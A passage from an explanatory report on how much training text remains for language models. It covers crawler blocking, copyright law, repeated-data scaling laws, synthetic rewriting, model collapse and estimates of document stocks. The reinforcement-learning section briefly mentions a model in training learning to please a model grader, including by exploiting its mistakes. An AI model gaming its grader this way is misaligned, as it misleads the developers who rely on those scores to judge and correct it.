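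The ratios apply only to text that ordinary software handles well. Conversion at this price may lose tables or formulas, and a developer that needs them has to pay for better software or for people to check the results. The ratios also don't show that the books are worth any of these prices, which depends on how much they improve a model.

### Websites that refuse crawlers

Permission is also becoming harder to get on the open web. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data, examined the crawler rules and terms of service of 14,000 web domains. In the year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used dataset made from Common Crawl, and 28% of the text from C4's most important and actively maintained sources. Sites whose terms of service restricted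 crawling accounted for 45% of C4.

Infrastructure companies have since made it easier for websites to refuse AI crawlers. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, began blocking these crawlers on new sites unless the owner allows them. Blocking is stronger than robots.txt, which is only a request that crawlers can ignore.

These restrictions limit access to new text more than old, because a developer that crawled a site in 2020 still has its pages. They therefore favour companies with large archives over newcomers. They can also turn a technical problem with documents into a legal one. If a website now refuses crawlers, for instance, developers cannot replace the truncated copies of its PDFs in Common Crawl.

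The audit doesn't show how much useful text developers have lost. Some developers ignore robots.txt, and others buy licences from the sites that block them. Much of the restricted material is also news, which often appears elsewhere in different wording.

### Free documents and rich laboratories

Much good text requires no permission to use. Works by the US federal government have no copyright in the United States, and neither do books published there before 1931. Harvard University released nearly a million mostly public-domain books as a dataset in 2025. Conversion can be most of the cost of using such documents, and old typefaces and faded scans make it harder. Hugging Face paid nothing for its PDFs but could not afford to run the best extraction method on all of them. Extraction is therefore most plausible as the barrier for old books, government reports and other free documents, and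 much less so for commercial books and journals.

Prices like these probably would not stop a frontier laboratory either. The Bartz settlement is less than 2% of the $81.3 billion that Entangled Text reports for Anthropic's flotation. Buying every PACER filing would cost about $500 million by the earlier estimate, which is a large but possible expense. If spending on text at these prices improved models more than spending the same money on chips, laboratories would probably keep buying text until it no longer did. A price can therefore shut out universities and small companies for years without limiting the most capable models.

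A laboratory cannot outspend an owner who won't sell. Thomson Reuters refused ROSS, and some authors and publishers who left the Anthropic settlement are suing separately. But an owner who refuses every laboratory can hold back the whole field only if the material has no close substitute. That may be true of some databases and company archives, but it seems unlikely for most individual books.

### Rules outside the United States

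The permission barrier also depends on the country. NPR's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026) points out that stronger protection for authors in the US would not bind developers elsewhere.

Japan is the most permissive of the large jurisdictions. Since 2019 its copyright law has allowed people to use works for data analysis, including commercial AI training, as long as the purpose is not to enjoy the expression itself and the use does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. The European Union also allows commercial text and data mining of works that a developer can lawfully access, but owners can opt out, using a machine-readable method for online material. A website's refusal to allow crawlers can therefore have legal force in Europe that it may not have in the US. China has no comparable exception specifically for data mining.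 Its 2023 rules on generative AI services require developers to use data from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, but it is less clear how strictly the authorities enforce this for training.

A developer might respond by training wherever the law is most lenient. The EU has tried to prevent this through its AI Act, which requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to have a policy for respecting opt-outs. According to the Act's preamble, the duty applies wherever the training took place. It is not yet clear whether regulators can enforce that against a company that trained its model in Japan.

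## The view that other data can take the documents' place

A third view is that developers can do without the missing documents, which both earlier explanations assume they need. A developer can train several times on the text it already has, use a model to rewrite that text into new training text, or train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check. If these methods keep working as models grow, a shortage of human-written documents need not limit progress, and better extraction or cheaper licences would matter little.

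### Training on the same text again

Repetition is the cheapest of these methods because it needs no new text at all. To measure what a repeated passage is worth, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. They modelled each repeat as worth slightly less than the one before, with the value falling by a constant fraction. Adding up the shrinking values gives the effective data, which is the amount of fresh text that would help the model equally:

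D′ = U + U × R∗ × (1 − e^(−R/R∗))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R∗ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and its estimated value from the experiments is about 15.

If a developer makes four passes over its data, R is 3. The three repeats are worth about 97%, 90% and 85% of a fresh pass, so the total is 3.7 times U. Four passes over the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would therefore be worth about 56 trillion fresh tokens. Each later pass adds less, so sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times U, and the total cannot exceed 16 times U because the exponential term shrinks to zero as R grows.

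The early part of this curve has good support. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that Python code could fill half of the training set without lowering scores on natural-language tasks. They estimate that doubling the data with code and then training for four passes would give eight times as many useful tokens.

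The formula also allows a comparison between repetition and new documents. Suppose a developer plans to train on 60 trillion tokens. Four passes over FineWeb would be worth 55.8 trillion fresh ones. Adding the 3 trillion tokens of FinePDFs would mean about 3.3 passes over a larger collection, worth 56.9 trillion, a gain of 2%. At this scale the extra quantity hardly matters. (Epoch AI's forecast of when text will run out already makes an allowance for repeated passes.)

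One weakness of the formula is that it never predicts harm. A model that sees a passage often enough starts to memorise it instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text. This is overfitting, and it makes the loss on new text rise. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for it. In their simplest version, repeated tokens count in full, but the loss goes up by

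P × R × N/U

where N is the number of parameters and P is a constant that they fitted to their experiments. The penalty grows with every repeat, and it is worst for a large model with little text. In one test, with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of compute, the 2023 law recommended a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes, while the new law recommended 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. Lovelace and colleagues trained both, and the larger model did better on new text and on a set of 19 language tasks.

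It is hard to say how much this matters for frontier models. The larger model in that test had 4.4 parameters for every unique token, whereas a model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion unique tokens would have about 0.07. If the penalty depends on that ratio, four passes over the data should do a frontier model little harm. But in the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chipmaker NVIDIA, argues that the newest models tolerate less repetition. Most of them are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Each expert sees only a fraction of the text, and practitioners find that more than about two passes hurts these models more than ordinary ones.

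Developers can reduce the harm, usually with weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes memorising harder. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how good a model could be with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens of text. For their largest models, the best weight decay was about 30 times the standard value. They also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions (ensembling). By their estimate, a standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the combined method. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

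Kim and colleagues also tried this on mathematical text chosen for mid-training. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens did better than ordinary training on all 73 billion. This suggests that a laboratory with spare computing power could get by with a fraction of the text. The result is important for anyone who hopes to sell small, high-quality collections, because mid-training is where such collections should matter most.

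Some researchers hoped that diffusion models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words instead of predicting the next one, would learn more from limited text than ordinary models. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reported such an advantage. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduced it at the usual weight decay, but it largely disappeared when both kinds of model were trained with strong weight decay. Hiding random words from an ordinary model during training still helped a little, about as much as having 1.3 times the unique text.

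The experiments that showed gains from stronger regularisation (measures against overfitting) used at most a few billion unique tokens, less than 0.05% of FineWeb. Kim and colleagues expect the gains to persist with more data, but nobody outside the laboratories can check this at frontier scale.

Some newer results also suggest that repetition becomes a poorer substitute for new text as models grow. Xu and colleagues found that having less unique text hurt larger models more, which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not account for. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, tested this with documents. They mixed 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of medical papers, with a smaller share of web text. For a model with 80 million parameters, the three best choices were 12, 16 and 24 passes over the papers. For a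 model with 520 million, the best was 8. With court decisions, the three best choices were 16, 24 and 32 passes for the smaller model, and the best for the larger one was 12. In both cases, a developer who used the smaller model's best setting for the larger model would have done much worse. However, the larger model had more than five parameters for every token of the documents, so its low tolerance for repetition may be a poor guide for a laboratory with a trillion tokens of papers.

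### Rewriting text into more text

Rewriting a page lets a developer train a model on the same content in new words instead of repeating the same words. The developer gives a small language model a document and an instruction, such as to turn it into questions and answers, and adds the output to the training set. Tramel gives the example of a sentence about California generating about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019, nearly a fifth of it from solar power. The rewritten sentence keeps the figures but changes most of the wording.

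Earlier projects asked large models to write textbooks from scratch. This worked well for training small models, but someone had to choose the topics, and the open collection Cosmopedia reached only about 27 billion tokens. Rewriting scales more easily because the web pages supply the topics. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), a dataset from NVIDIA, has 6.3 trillion tokens, and Tramel puts the synthetic part at 1.9 trillion. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the model, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web text. The rewritten text alone is more than twice the size of FinePDFs.

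*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes DatologyAI's method of making synthetic training data by rewriting web pages. DatologyAI trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters to compare its dataset with other synthetic datasets, each mixed with ordinary web text. After 180 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 63.7% on 14 benchmarks with BeyondWeb, 61.1% with the best synthetic part of Nemotron-CC, and 56.6% with RedPajama, a web dataset. With BeyondWeb, the model matched RedPajama's final result after 23.2 billion tokens, which is 7.7 times faster. Some of the advantage over RedPajama probably comes from the source pages, which DatologyAI selected carefully, while RedPajama is only lightly filtered. DatologyAI sells data curation, so independent evidence would be useful.

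The team also tested whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage by training a small model on 20 billion tokens of different kinds. Twenty billion unique tokens of web text gave an average score of 46.2%, and ten billion tokens seen twice gave 45.5%. Having a model continue existing passages in the same style made up the difference but did no better than the unique text. Training with BeyondWeb's rewritten text gave 50.4%. However, the models that wrote the synthetic text had trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so this gain may not show a way past the limit of human text. The team acknowledges that its continuation model may have added knowledge of its own, and the same could be true of the rewriting.

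In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), from Hugging Face and two other institutions, report the largest systematic comparison so far of ways to rewrite web text as training data. They generated over a trillion tokens and, for each variant, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, usually half synthetic and half web text. The instruction given to the rewriting model mattered most. Many instructions from earlier work produced training text no better than DCLM, a well-filtered web dataset, which scored 13.8 on their scale. Turning pages into mathematics problems, tables, lists of questions or tutorials did better, scoring 14.3 to 15.3. Their final dataset, FinePhrase, has 486 billion tokens, and its best part scored 17.2.

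FinePhrase was also cheap to make. The rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters and needed about 14,700 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $40,000 at the $2.50 to $3 an hour that Tramel assumes for renting a GPU. That is less than $1,000 per ten billion tokens. Buying enough used books to supply ten billion tokens would cost about $1 million, and converting their pages to text would alone cost $5,700. If the two kinds of text were equally useful, few developers would use the books.

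The benchmark scores probably exaggerate how useful the synthetic text is. Niklaus and colleagues found the largest gain, almost 19 points, on a test in which the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Text full of questions and answers is good practice for that test. On two tests of everyday common sense, models trained with the rewritten text did slightly worse than those trained on DCLM. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the benchmark.

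### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that models trained on the output of other models get worse, a problem called model collapse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 by training a model, using its output to train the next one, and repeating the process. Rare content disappeared first, and the output became less and less varied.

Sampling alone can remove rare facts from model-generated data. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new documents, there is about a 37% chance that none of them contains the fact. A next model trained only on those documents cannot recover the facts missing from them, and each further generation loses more.

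The objection is correct when each model generation's output replaces the previous data, but developers usually keep the human text and add synthetic text to it. According to Tramel's summary of later research, mixing in real data prevents collapse. Rewriting also starts from a human document, which can reintroduce rare content that a model generating text without a source would leave out. Tramel cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which rewritten text caused no deterioration, while a high proportion of textbook-style text did.

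Niklaus and colleagues found a milder form of collapse within a single generation. When they asked one model for 10,000 mathematics problems, 7,619 of its outputs began with the same word. A model that followed instructions less closely, and often failed to finish its solutions, produced more varied text and better training data. Synthetic text alone usually did worse than a mixture with web text. For tutorials, synthetic text alone scored 12.3 and the mixture scored 14.3. Collapse therefore seems manageable for a developer who checks for variety and keeps enough human text.

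The size of the training set depends on how much of it must be human text. Niklaus and colleagues got their best results with 60 to 80% synthetic text, while in the study of 1,000 models, about a third worked best. At 60 to 80%, 15 trillion tokens of human text would support a training set of 37.5 to 75 trillion tokens in a single pass. Synthetic text therefore raises the limit on training data but doesn't remove it, because some human text is still needed. That text can come from ordinary web pages, so the need for it is not by itself a reason to extract text from difficult documents. It may become one if model-written pages spread across the web, since a book printed in 1990 is certain to be human work.

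### Problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning does not need new human text to imitate. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program checks each answer by comparing it with a known result or by running the model's code against tests. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, so the supply of training examples grows with computing power. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that this method alone had raised its R1-Zero model's score on a mathematics competition for US school pupils from 15.6% to 71.0%.

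Such a gain suggests that more text is not the only way to improve a model, and developers have since moved more of their computing to later stages of training. But R1-Zero had already been pretrained on almost 15 trillion tokens. Tramel cites research in which reinforcement learning mostly strengthened patterns the model had learned in pretraining, and he concludes that pretraining limits how capable a model can become. That conclusion may be too strong, because longer reinforcement learning runs on harder problems could produce methods that were never in the text.

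Another experiment he describes is better evidence that pretraining matters. Researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, a fifth of which were worked reasoning in mathematics, code and science. After reinforcement learning, it solved 32.4% of a set of programming problems, compared with 13.2% for a model trained without the reasoning data. The early training data clearly affected what the later stage could achieve. But the useful data here was reasoning, and a model can generate much of that itself.

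Reinforcement learning is much weaker where no program can check the answer. A test can show that code runs, but no comparable test exists for a historian's judgement about why a government fell or a lawyer's advice on whether to settle. Developers can use another model to grade such answers, but the model in training may then learn to give whatever answers the grader scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. In medicine, a check may exist but take years, because someone has to wait to see what happens to the patient.

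Training a model on answers that a program checks is also a slow way to teach it facts. If the program marks each attempt only as right or wrong, the model gets at most one bit of information from it, even if the attempt is thousands of words long. In pretraining, the model's predictions are corrected at every token on a page. A model could guess at the boiling point of an obscure compound until the program accepted an answer, but someone would first have to give the program the right value, probably from a document.

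### New facts and better use of old ones

The case for doing without documents is strongest when a model has not learned enough from the text it already has. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, designed a method called SynPro to isolate this effect. They gave models of up to 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that compute-optimal training calls for. They then trained a small model to rewrite that text, rewarding it for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering material that the main model had not yet learned. When the main model stopped improving, they retrained the rewriter and generated another batch.

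SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as plain repetition. In the two larger models, it even outperformed the same amount of unique web text. The rewriter was supposed to add no outside facts, so most of the gain presumably came from better use of the facts already in the original text. However, the rewriter had been pretrained on much more text and could have added some knowledge from it.

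Niklaus and colleagues also found that a rewriter with 27 billion parameters did no better than one with a billion, except with one complicated instruction. Larger models know more, so if synthetic text helped mainly by passing on the rewriter's knowledge, the larger rewriter should have produced better text. This leak of knowledge therefore seems less important. The finding is also encouraging for frontier laboratories, which have no more knowledgeable model to copy from.

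Rewriting existing text cannot give a model a fact that appears in neither the source nor the rewriter's memory. If the only record of how a dam's foundations behaved in 1962 is an engineer's report in a filing cabinet, rewriting other text will not recover that information. Mathematics and programming are partial exceptions, because a model can prove a new theorem or find out what a program does by running it. In history, law, medicine and engineering, someone has to have observed most of the facts and written them down.

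The benchmarks in these studies would hardly show whether a model lacked such facts. SynPro's tests cover common sense, school science and general language understanding, and most of the knowledge they test appears on thousands of web pages. A model could score well on all of them without having learned anything about the dam. The results are good evidence that a shortage of text need not stop general improvement, but much weaker evidence about specialised knowledge.

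Rewriting could make good documents either more or less valuable. It makes them more valuable if each one can become ten useful training texts, and less valuable if a rewritten bad page is as good as a rewritten good one. Niklaus and colleagues compared web pages with high and low scores for educational quality. Models trained on the raw pages scored 11.8 and 8.8. When each training set was half rewritten pages and half high-quality web text, the scores were 14.3 for rewriting the good pages and 13.0 for rewriting the bad ones. The gap shrank by more than half, and even the mixture with rewritten bad pages beat the good pages alone. (Some of the narrowing comes from the high-quality half that both sets shared.)

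DatologyAI's team found an even smaller difference. Rewriting good pages gave an average of 49.2%, and rewriting poor ones gave 48.6%, even though the good pages were already in the training set and the poor ones added new material. Both results suggest that developers can now cheaply produce clear writing, one of the main attractions of books and papers, but that the source still matters a little.

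For teaching a model facts, the evidence suggests that other data can't take the documents' place. Tramel describes an experiment in which a model turned source documents into timelines, concept maps and memory aids. After training on these, a model with 8 billion parameters recalled rare facts as well as one with 405 billion. Such a method makes documents that contain rare facts more valuable, because the model retains more of what they contain.

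Writing new problems can also depend on documents. To make 9 million science examples, NVIDIA's researchers gave a model passages, such as one on a reaction in organic chemistry, and asked it for a difficult question on each subject. A model then answered the questions without seeing the passages, so it had to reason instead of copying. Technical reports could supply passages on subjects that the web covers badly and, in some fields, the measured results needed to check the answers.

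A developer may not need to train a model on all these facts if the model can search a collection and read the relevant page when a question comes up. The collection would still have to be accessible and legible. Search works for looking up a court's decision on a particular point. It is less likely to replace the judgement an experienced lawyer gets from reading thousands of cases, because there it isn't obvious what to search for.

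BeyondWeb, SynPro and FinePhrase all start from web pages, so they don't show whether rewritten books or reports would do better than rewritten web text. A fair comparison would give both the same budget, including the cost of getting the documents, and would test the models on specialised questions as well as the usual benchmarks. Rewritten web text would be much cheaper, so the documents would have to make up for their higher cost with knowledge that the web pages lack.

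## How much text is left on the web and in documents

The value of hard-to-extract documents depends partly on how much text they hold compared with the web. Nobody has counted either directly. Villalobos and colleagues made the best-known estimate for the web by multiplying a few quantities that they could measure or guess, and the same kind of arithmetic works for books, papers and court filings. These estimates include text that developers have already used, so a given laboratory has less left than they suggest, and only the laboratory knows how much less.

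### How Epoch AI sized the web

Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the public web and estimated the index's size from search result counts. They measured the share of pages containing each of 100 words in a large sample of clean web text, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 1% of the sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. Estimates from the 100 words varied widely, with a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval of 100 to 1,200 billion.

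Google's result counts are not very reliable. The team took its counts from Google's programming interface, but the ordinary search page shows only about half as many results for the same words, and using those counts would halve the estimate. But a report cited in the paper puts Google's index at 400 billion documents. Both alternatives fall within the interval.

The other two quantities are easier to measure. The average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021, and the team settled on 7,000. A token takes up about 4 bytes. The central values give:

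250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper reports a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. The median probably differs from the product because it comes from a simulation that treats each quantity as a range. For example, the paper gives a range of 2 to 5 bytes per token, and a log-normal distribution with that range has a median of 3.2 bytes instead of 4. That change alone would raise the product to about 550 trillion tokens. The estimate for Common Crawl, which has 75 billion unique addresses, is 130 trillion tokens.

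Villalobos and colleagues also made an estimate based on the number of people online. They estimated that internet users uploaded 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024, scaled this to the number of users in each earlier year, and added up the years to get 3,100 trillion tokens. This total includes closed platforms such as Facebook, so it is an upper limit for the indexed web and only a weak check on the lower figure.

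### From raw text to usable text

Villalobos and colleagues assume that developers can use only 10 to 40% of web text without significantly hurting performance. The lower end comes from an experiment in which a model did best when trained on about a tenth of the original text. This range gives 51 to 204 trillion tokens when applied to the median estimate of 510 trillion, with a midpoint of about 102 trillion on a logarithmic scale. The team then multiplies by an allowance for training on the same text repeatedly, which it caps at five, to get the effective stock.

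Villalobos and colleagues give two figures for the effective stock. Their web summary has about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion, while their paper has around 400 trillion at the point when training runs catch up with the supply. They don't explain the difference, but the figures probably refer to different years. In the summary, training repeatedly on the same text makes the effective stock two to five times the unique text. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 3.2, which turns 102 trillion tokens into 323 trillion in 2024. If the web's text then grows by 5% a year, the middle of the team's assumed range, the stock reaches 393 trillion by 2028, the median estimate for when the supply runs out.

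The summary's estimate that the stock could support a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations also suggests that this is right. At 20 tokens per parameter, that run would need about 408 trillion tokens, which matches the paper's figure and not the summary's. Either way, the difference is small compared with the tenfold width of the interval.

Epoch AI doesn't seem to have revised the supply model since. *AI in 2030*, which it published in 2025, puts the stock of public human text between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens, the same range as in the 2024 summary.

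The web figure to compare with documents is the 102 trillion tokens before repetition, because a developer can repeat documents too. That figure may be too high. Many pages appear several times in FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens of English text. In its May 2024 estimate of all the text in the world, the blog Educating Silicon puts FineWeb's unique text at only 3 to 4 trillion tokens. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, so unique text of similar quality in all languages should come to 7 to 9 trillion tokens. That is 5 to 7% of Common Crawl's 130 trillion, below the range that Villalobos and colleagues assume. If the same share of Google's index is usable, the web has about 30 trillion tokens of unique good text.

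The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, since it assumes that only text that passes FineWeb's filters is useful. But it does reveal a weakness in the effective stock. A dataset like FineWeb already contains many copies of popular pages, so multiplying its size by an allowance for repetition counts some of the repetition twice.

### Books, papers, patents and court filings

Educating Silicon used the same method for documents, multiplying the number of items by their average length. The blogger assumes 0.75 words per token, slightly fewer than Epoch AI's 0.8.

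| Stock | How the estimate works | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Academic articles | 180 million articles of 4,500 words | 1 trillion |
| Patents | 13 million grants and 7.7 million applications, of varying length | 0.2 trillion |
| US federal court documents | Over 1 billion documents of 9.1 pages, at 200 words a page | 2.7 trillion |
| Google Books | 40 million scanned books of 90,000 words | 4.8 trillion |
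| Every unique book | 180 million titles of 90,000 words | 21 trillion |
| Good web text, all languages | A guess | 60 to 160 trillion |

The figure for web text is the weakest in the table. The blogger calls the reasoning behind it extremely crude and asks readers for a better number. The web text estimate overlaps with the range of 51 to 204 trillion from Epoch AI's model, but this is only mild support because both start from Common Crawl.

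The article count starts from a 2014 study that found 114 million English-language papers on the web. English accounts for most academic publishing, so the total then was probably around 140 million. Researchers have since published 4 to 5 million a year, which brings the total to about 180 million. At 4,500 words each, those articles come to 810 billion words, or 1.1 trillion tokens. If all 20.7 million patents were as long as a modern application, at about 12,000 words, they would come to a third of a trillion tokens. The blogger judged the total to be lower because older patents are shorter and many applications repeat the text of the grant.

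The court figure is uncertain. The number of documents and their average length date from 2014, and the 200 words per page come from a quick look at a sample, in which a surprising number of documents were handwritten. Legal text also needs more tokens for the same number of words. Villalobos and colleagues found that one common tokenizer (a program that splits text into tokens) averaged 3.5 characters per token on legal text and 4.15 on books. At 10 cents a page, buying a billion filings that average 9.1 pages would cost up to 910 million dollars, nearly twice the estimate based on five pages. The fee cap on long documents would reduce this somewhat.

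Books make up over four-fifths of the document total. Google counted about 130 million distinct titles in 2010. Publishers release up to a million more each year, and self-publishing raises that to as many as 4 million. Fourteen years at the higher rate bring the total to 186 million, which the blogger lowers to about 180 million. At 90,000 words per book, that is 16.2 trillion words, or 21.6 trillion tokens at 0.75 words per token. Without self-published books, the estimate falls to about 140 million titles and 17 trillion tokens.

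The average length of a book is less certain. The blogger's figure of 90,000 words is 120,000 tokens, which agrees with a DeepMind paper on a sample of 4 million books. But a later DeepMind paper lists 20.5 million English books with 3.4 trillion tokens, or 167,000 per book, and the blogger could not explain the difference. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) describes a collection of 1,075,899 volumes from Harvard's library with 248 to 311 billion tokens, depending on the tokenizer. That is at least 230,000 tokens per volume, almost twice the blogger's figure. If every book were that long, the world's books would hold 41 trillion tokens.

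Harvard's books are probably longer than average. They come from a research library and date mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, while many self-published e-books are short. The conversion from bytes to tokens does not explain the difference. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports a median of 4.1 bytes per token for 500 of the Harvard books and 4.2 for 500 scientific PDFs, close to the 4 bytes Epoch AI uses for web pages. A total of 17 to 41 trillion tokens for all books therefore seems reasonable, with 21 trillion near the low end of that range.

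### What people have collected so far

Open collections of documents are much smaller than these totals. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text gathered from 30 sources in late 2024. The paper compares it with Common Corpus, a multilingual collection of 7.4 terabytes built on similar principles. At 4 bytes per token, each would be about 1.9 trillion tokens, but the Common Pile's total also includes source code, web pages, online discussions and video transcripts. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a similar collection for German. Ai2's peS2o, a widely used open collection of scientific papers released in 2023, covers about 40 million papers, but only about 8 million in full.

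| Collection | Year | Approximate tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinePDFs | 2025 | 3 trillion | PDFs from the web |
| Common Pile | 2025 | 1.9 trillion | Openly licensed text and code |
| Common Corpus | 2024 | 1.9 trillion | Open text in many languages |
| Institutional Books | 2025 | 242 billion | Harvard library books |
| German Commons | 2025 | 154 billion | Openly licensed German text |
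| peS2o | 2023 | 50 to 60 billion | Scientific papers and abstracts |

Harvard's collection has about 1% of the estimated text in all books, and peS2o has about 5% of the text in academic articles. Educating Silicon estimates that the free RECAP archive holds around 30 billion tokens, or about 1% of the text in US court filings.

Copyright explains much of the gap. Kandpal and colleagues accept only licences that allow anyone to use, change and share a work for any purpose, so they leave out papers whose licences forbid commercial use. They also reject whole sources whose licence information they don't trust, because people often repost copyrighted works under a false open licence. Most of the books they include are old enough that their copyright has expired.

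File format also accounts for some of the gap. Kandpal and colleagues took only the documents available as plain text from the US government's publishing office and its site for proposed regulations. Copyright didn't prevent them from using reports that exist only as PDFs, so the obstacle was extraction. It is hard to say how much text they lost, because Educating Silicon lists government documents among the sources it didn't estimate.

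For court records, the Common Pile draws on the Caselaw Access Project, which has 40 million pages of federal and state decisions from 365 years. PACER has about 9 billion pages by the blogger's figures, and most of the difference is lawyers' filings. The judges' decisions are free and probably the most useful part, so an open developer has a much better legal collection than the ratio of pages suggests.

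A frontier lab may have a much smaller gap to close. DeepMind's 3.4 trillion tokens of English books are 14 times the size of Harvard's release. Educating Silicon takes them to be the English part of Google Books, which Google had scanned for its search service. Shadow libraries, pirate sites of the kind Anthropic used, hold about 31 million books, or 3.9 trillion tokens by the blogger's count. The sizes of open collections are therefore a much better guide to what universities and small companies lack than to what Google lacks.

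### What the counts miss or include twice

Google indexes PDFs along with web pages, so Epoch AI's model probably counts each PDF as a web page of average length, about 1,750 tokens. PDFs in FinePDFs average about 6,300 tokens (about 3 trillion tokens across 475 million documents), so the model would miss most of the text in PDFs.

Common Crawl truncates files over a size limit, which makes it harder to correct for this. Hugging Face recovered only a little over half of the truncated files, and such files held 63% of the text in the 2021 crawl that Foppiano studied. If the files it lost were as long as the ones it recovered, complete copies of them would have raised FinePDFs from 3 trillion tokens to about 4.2 trillion. Common Crawl raised the limit in March 2025, but Foppiano estimates that files over the new limit would still hold 30% of the text, because a few very long documents contain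 so much of it. In the 2021 crawl, 3% of the PDFs held half the text.

The PDFs that Common Crawl has never visited are a larger unknown. Google's index is about 3.3 times the size of Common Crawl, so if PDFs are equally common in the rest of Google's index, the indexed web would have about 10 trillion tokens of usable PDF text. This is less than a tenth of the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of the raw web, but more than all the articles, patents and US court filings combined.

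In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls, from 2012 to 2025, of the German Academic Web, an archive of university websites. They searched for near-duplicates of its German documents in German Commons and in the German parts of FinePDFs and FineWeb2, Hugging Face's multilingual web dataset, and found no match for 82% of the PDFs and 89% of the web pages. The test can miss some duplicates, but the result suggests that even well-known institutions have a lot of public text that the standard datasets lack.

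In the same comparison, only 3% of the German PDFs had a near-duplicate in FineWeb2. PDFs therefore mostly don't repeat text from web pages, and counting both should involve little double counting. The overlap may be larger for English-language journals, which often publish each article as both a PDF and a web page.

Repeated copies of the same PDF are much more common. Idahl and colleagues started with 84.9 million captured PDFs, of which 15 million were distinct files. After extraction and another round of deduplication, 10.6 million texts remained, so an estimate of the amount of text based on the number of captures would have been about eight times too high.

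Book collections overlap heavily. Educating Silicon suggests that Google Books contains most of the Library of Congress, and Harvard's books were scanned as part of Google's project. The shadow libraries have more recent e-books, so they overlap less with Google's scans, but nobody knows by how much. Adding these collections together would therefore count many books more than once. The estimate for every unique book avoids this problem by counting titles, although it may count a new edition as a new title.

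Language affects the web estimate more than the document estimate. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but Villalobos and colleagues cite another source's estimate that only 20% of the web's content is in English. If the lower figure is right, Common Crawl and perhaps Google miss a lot of text in other languages, and the web could be 2.25 times as large as estimated. Academic writing is more often in English. Educating Silicon assumes that three-quarters of articles are in English, and Idahl and colleagues found slightly more English text than German even on German university sites.

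Court records outside the United States are the largest omission from the document table. Educating Silicon cites a project that has collected about 50 billion tokens of German court decisions and estimates that these are only 1% of all German decisions. That would imply 5 trillion tokens for Germany and perhaps tens of trillions worldwide, an amount comparable to books. However, much of this text repeats standard wording, and most countries don't make it available.

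### Private text

Private text is a much larger supply than public documents. Educating Silicon estimates that companies store 650 trillion tokens of instant messages and 1,200 trillion of email. Villalobos and colleagues put closed platforms such as Facebook at about 760 trillion and instant messages at over 1,000 trillion. (They seem to have converted words to tokens the wrong way round for messages, so their method should give a figure more than half as large again.)

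Developers can use very little of the text on closed platforms and in private messages. Training on private messages would violate their writers' privacy and invite lawsuits, and the text is split among competing companies. Its quality is also doubtful, since the average WhatsApp message has fewer than six words. Even Meta reportedly used none of its users' data for Llama 3. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding all the closed platforms and messages would delay a shortage of training text by only about a year and a half.

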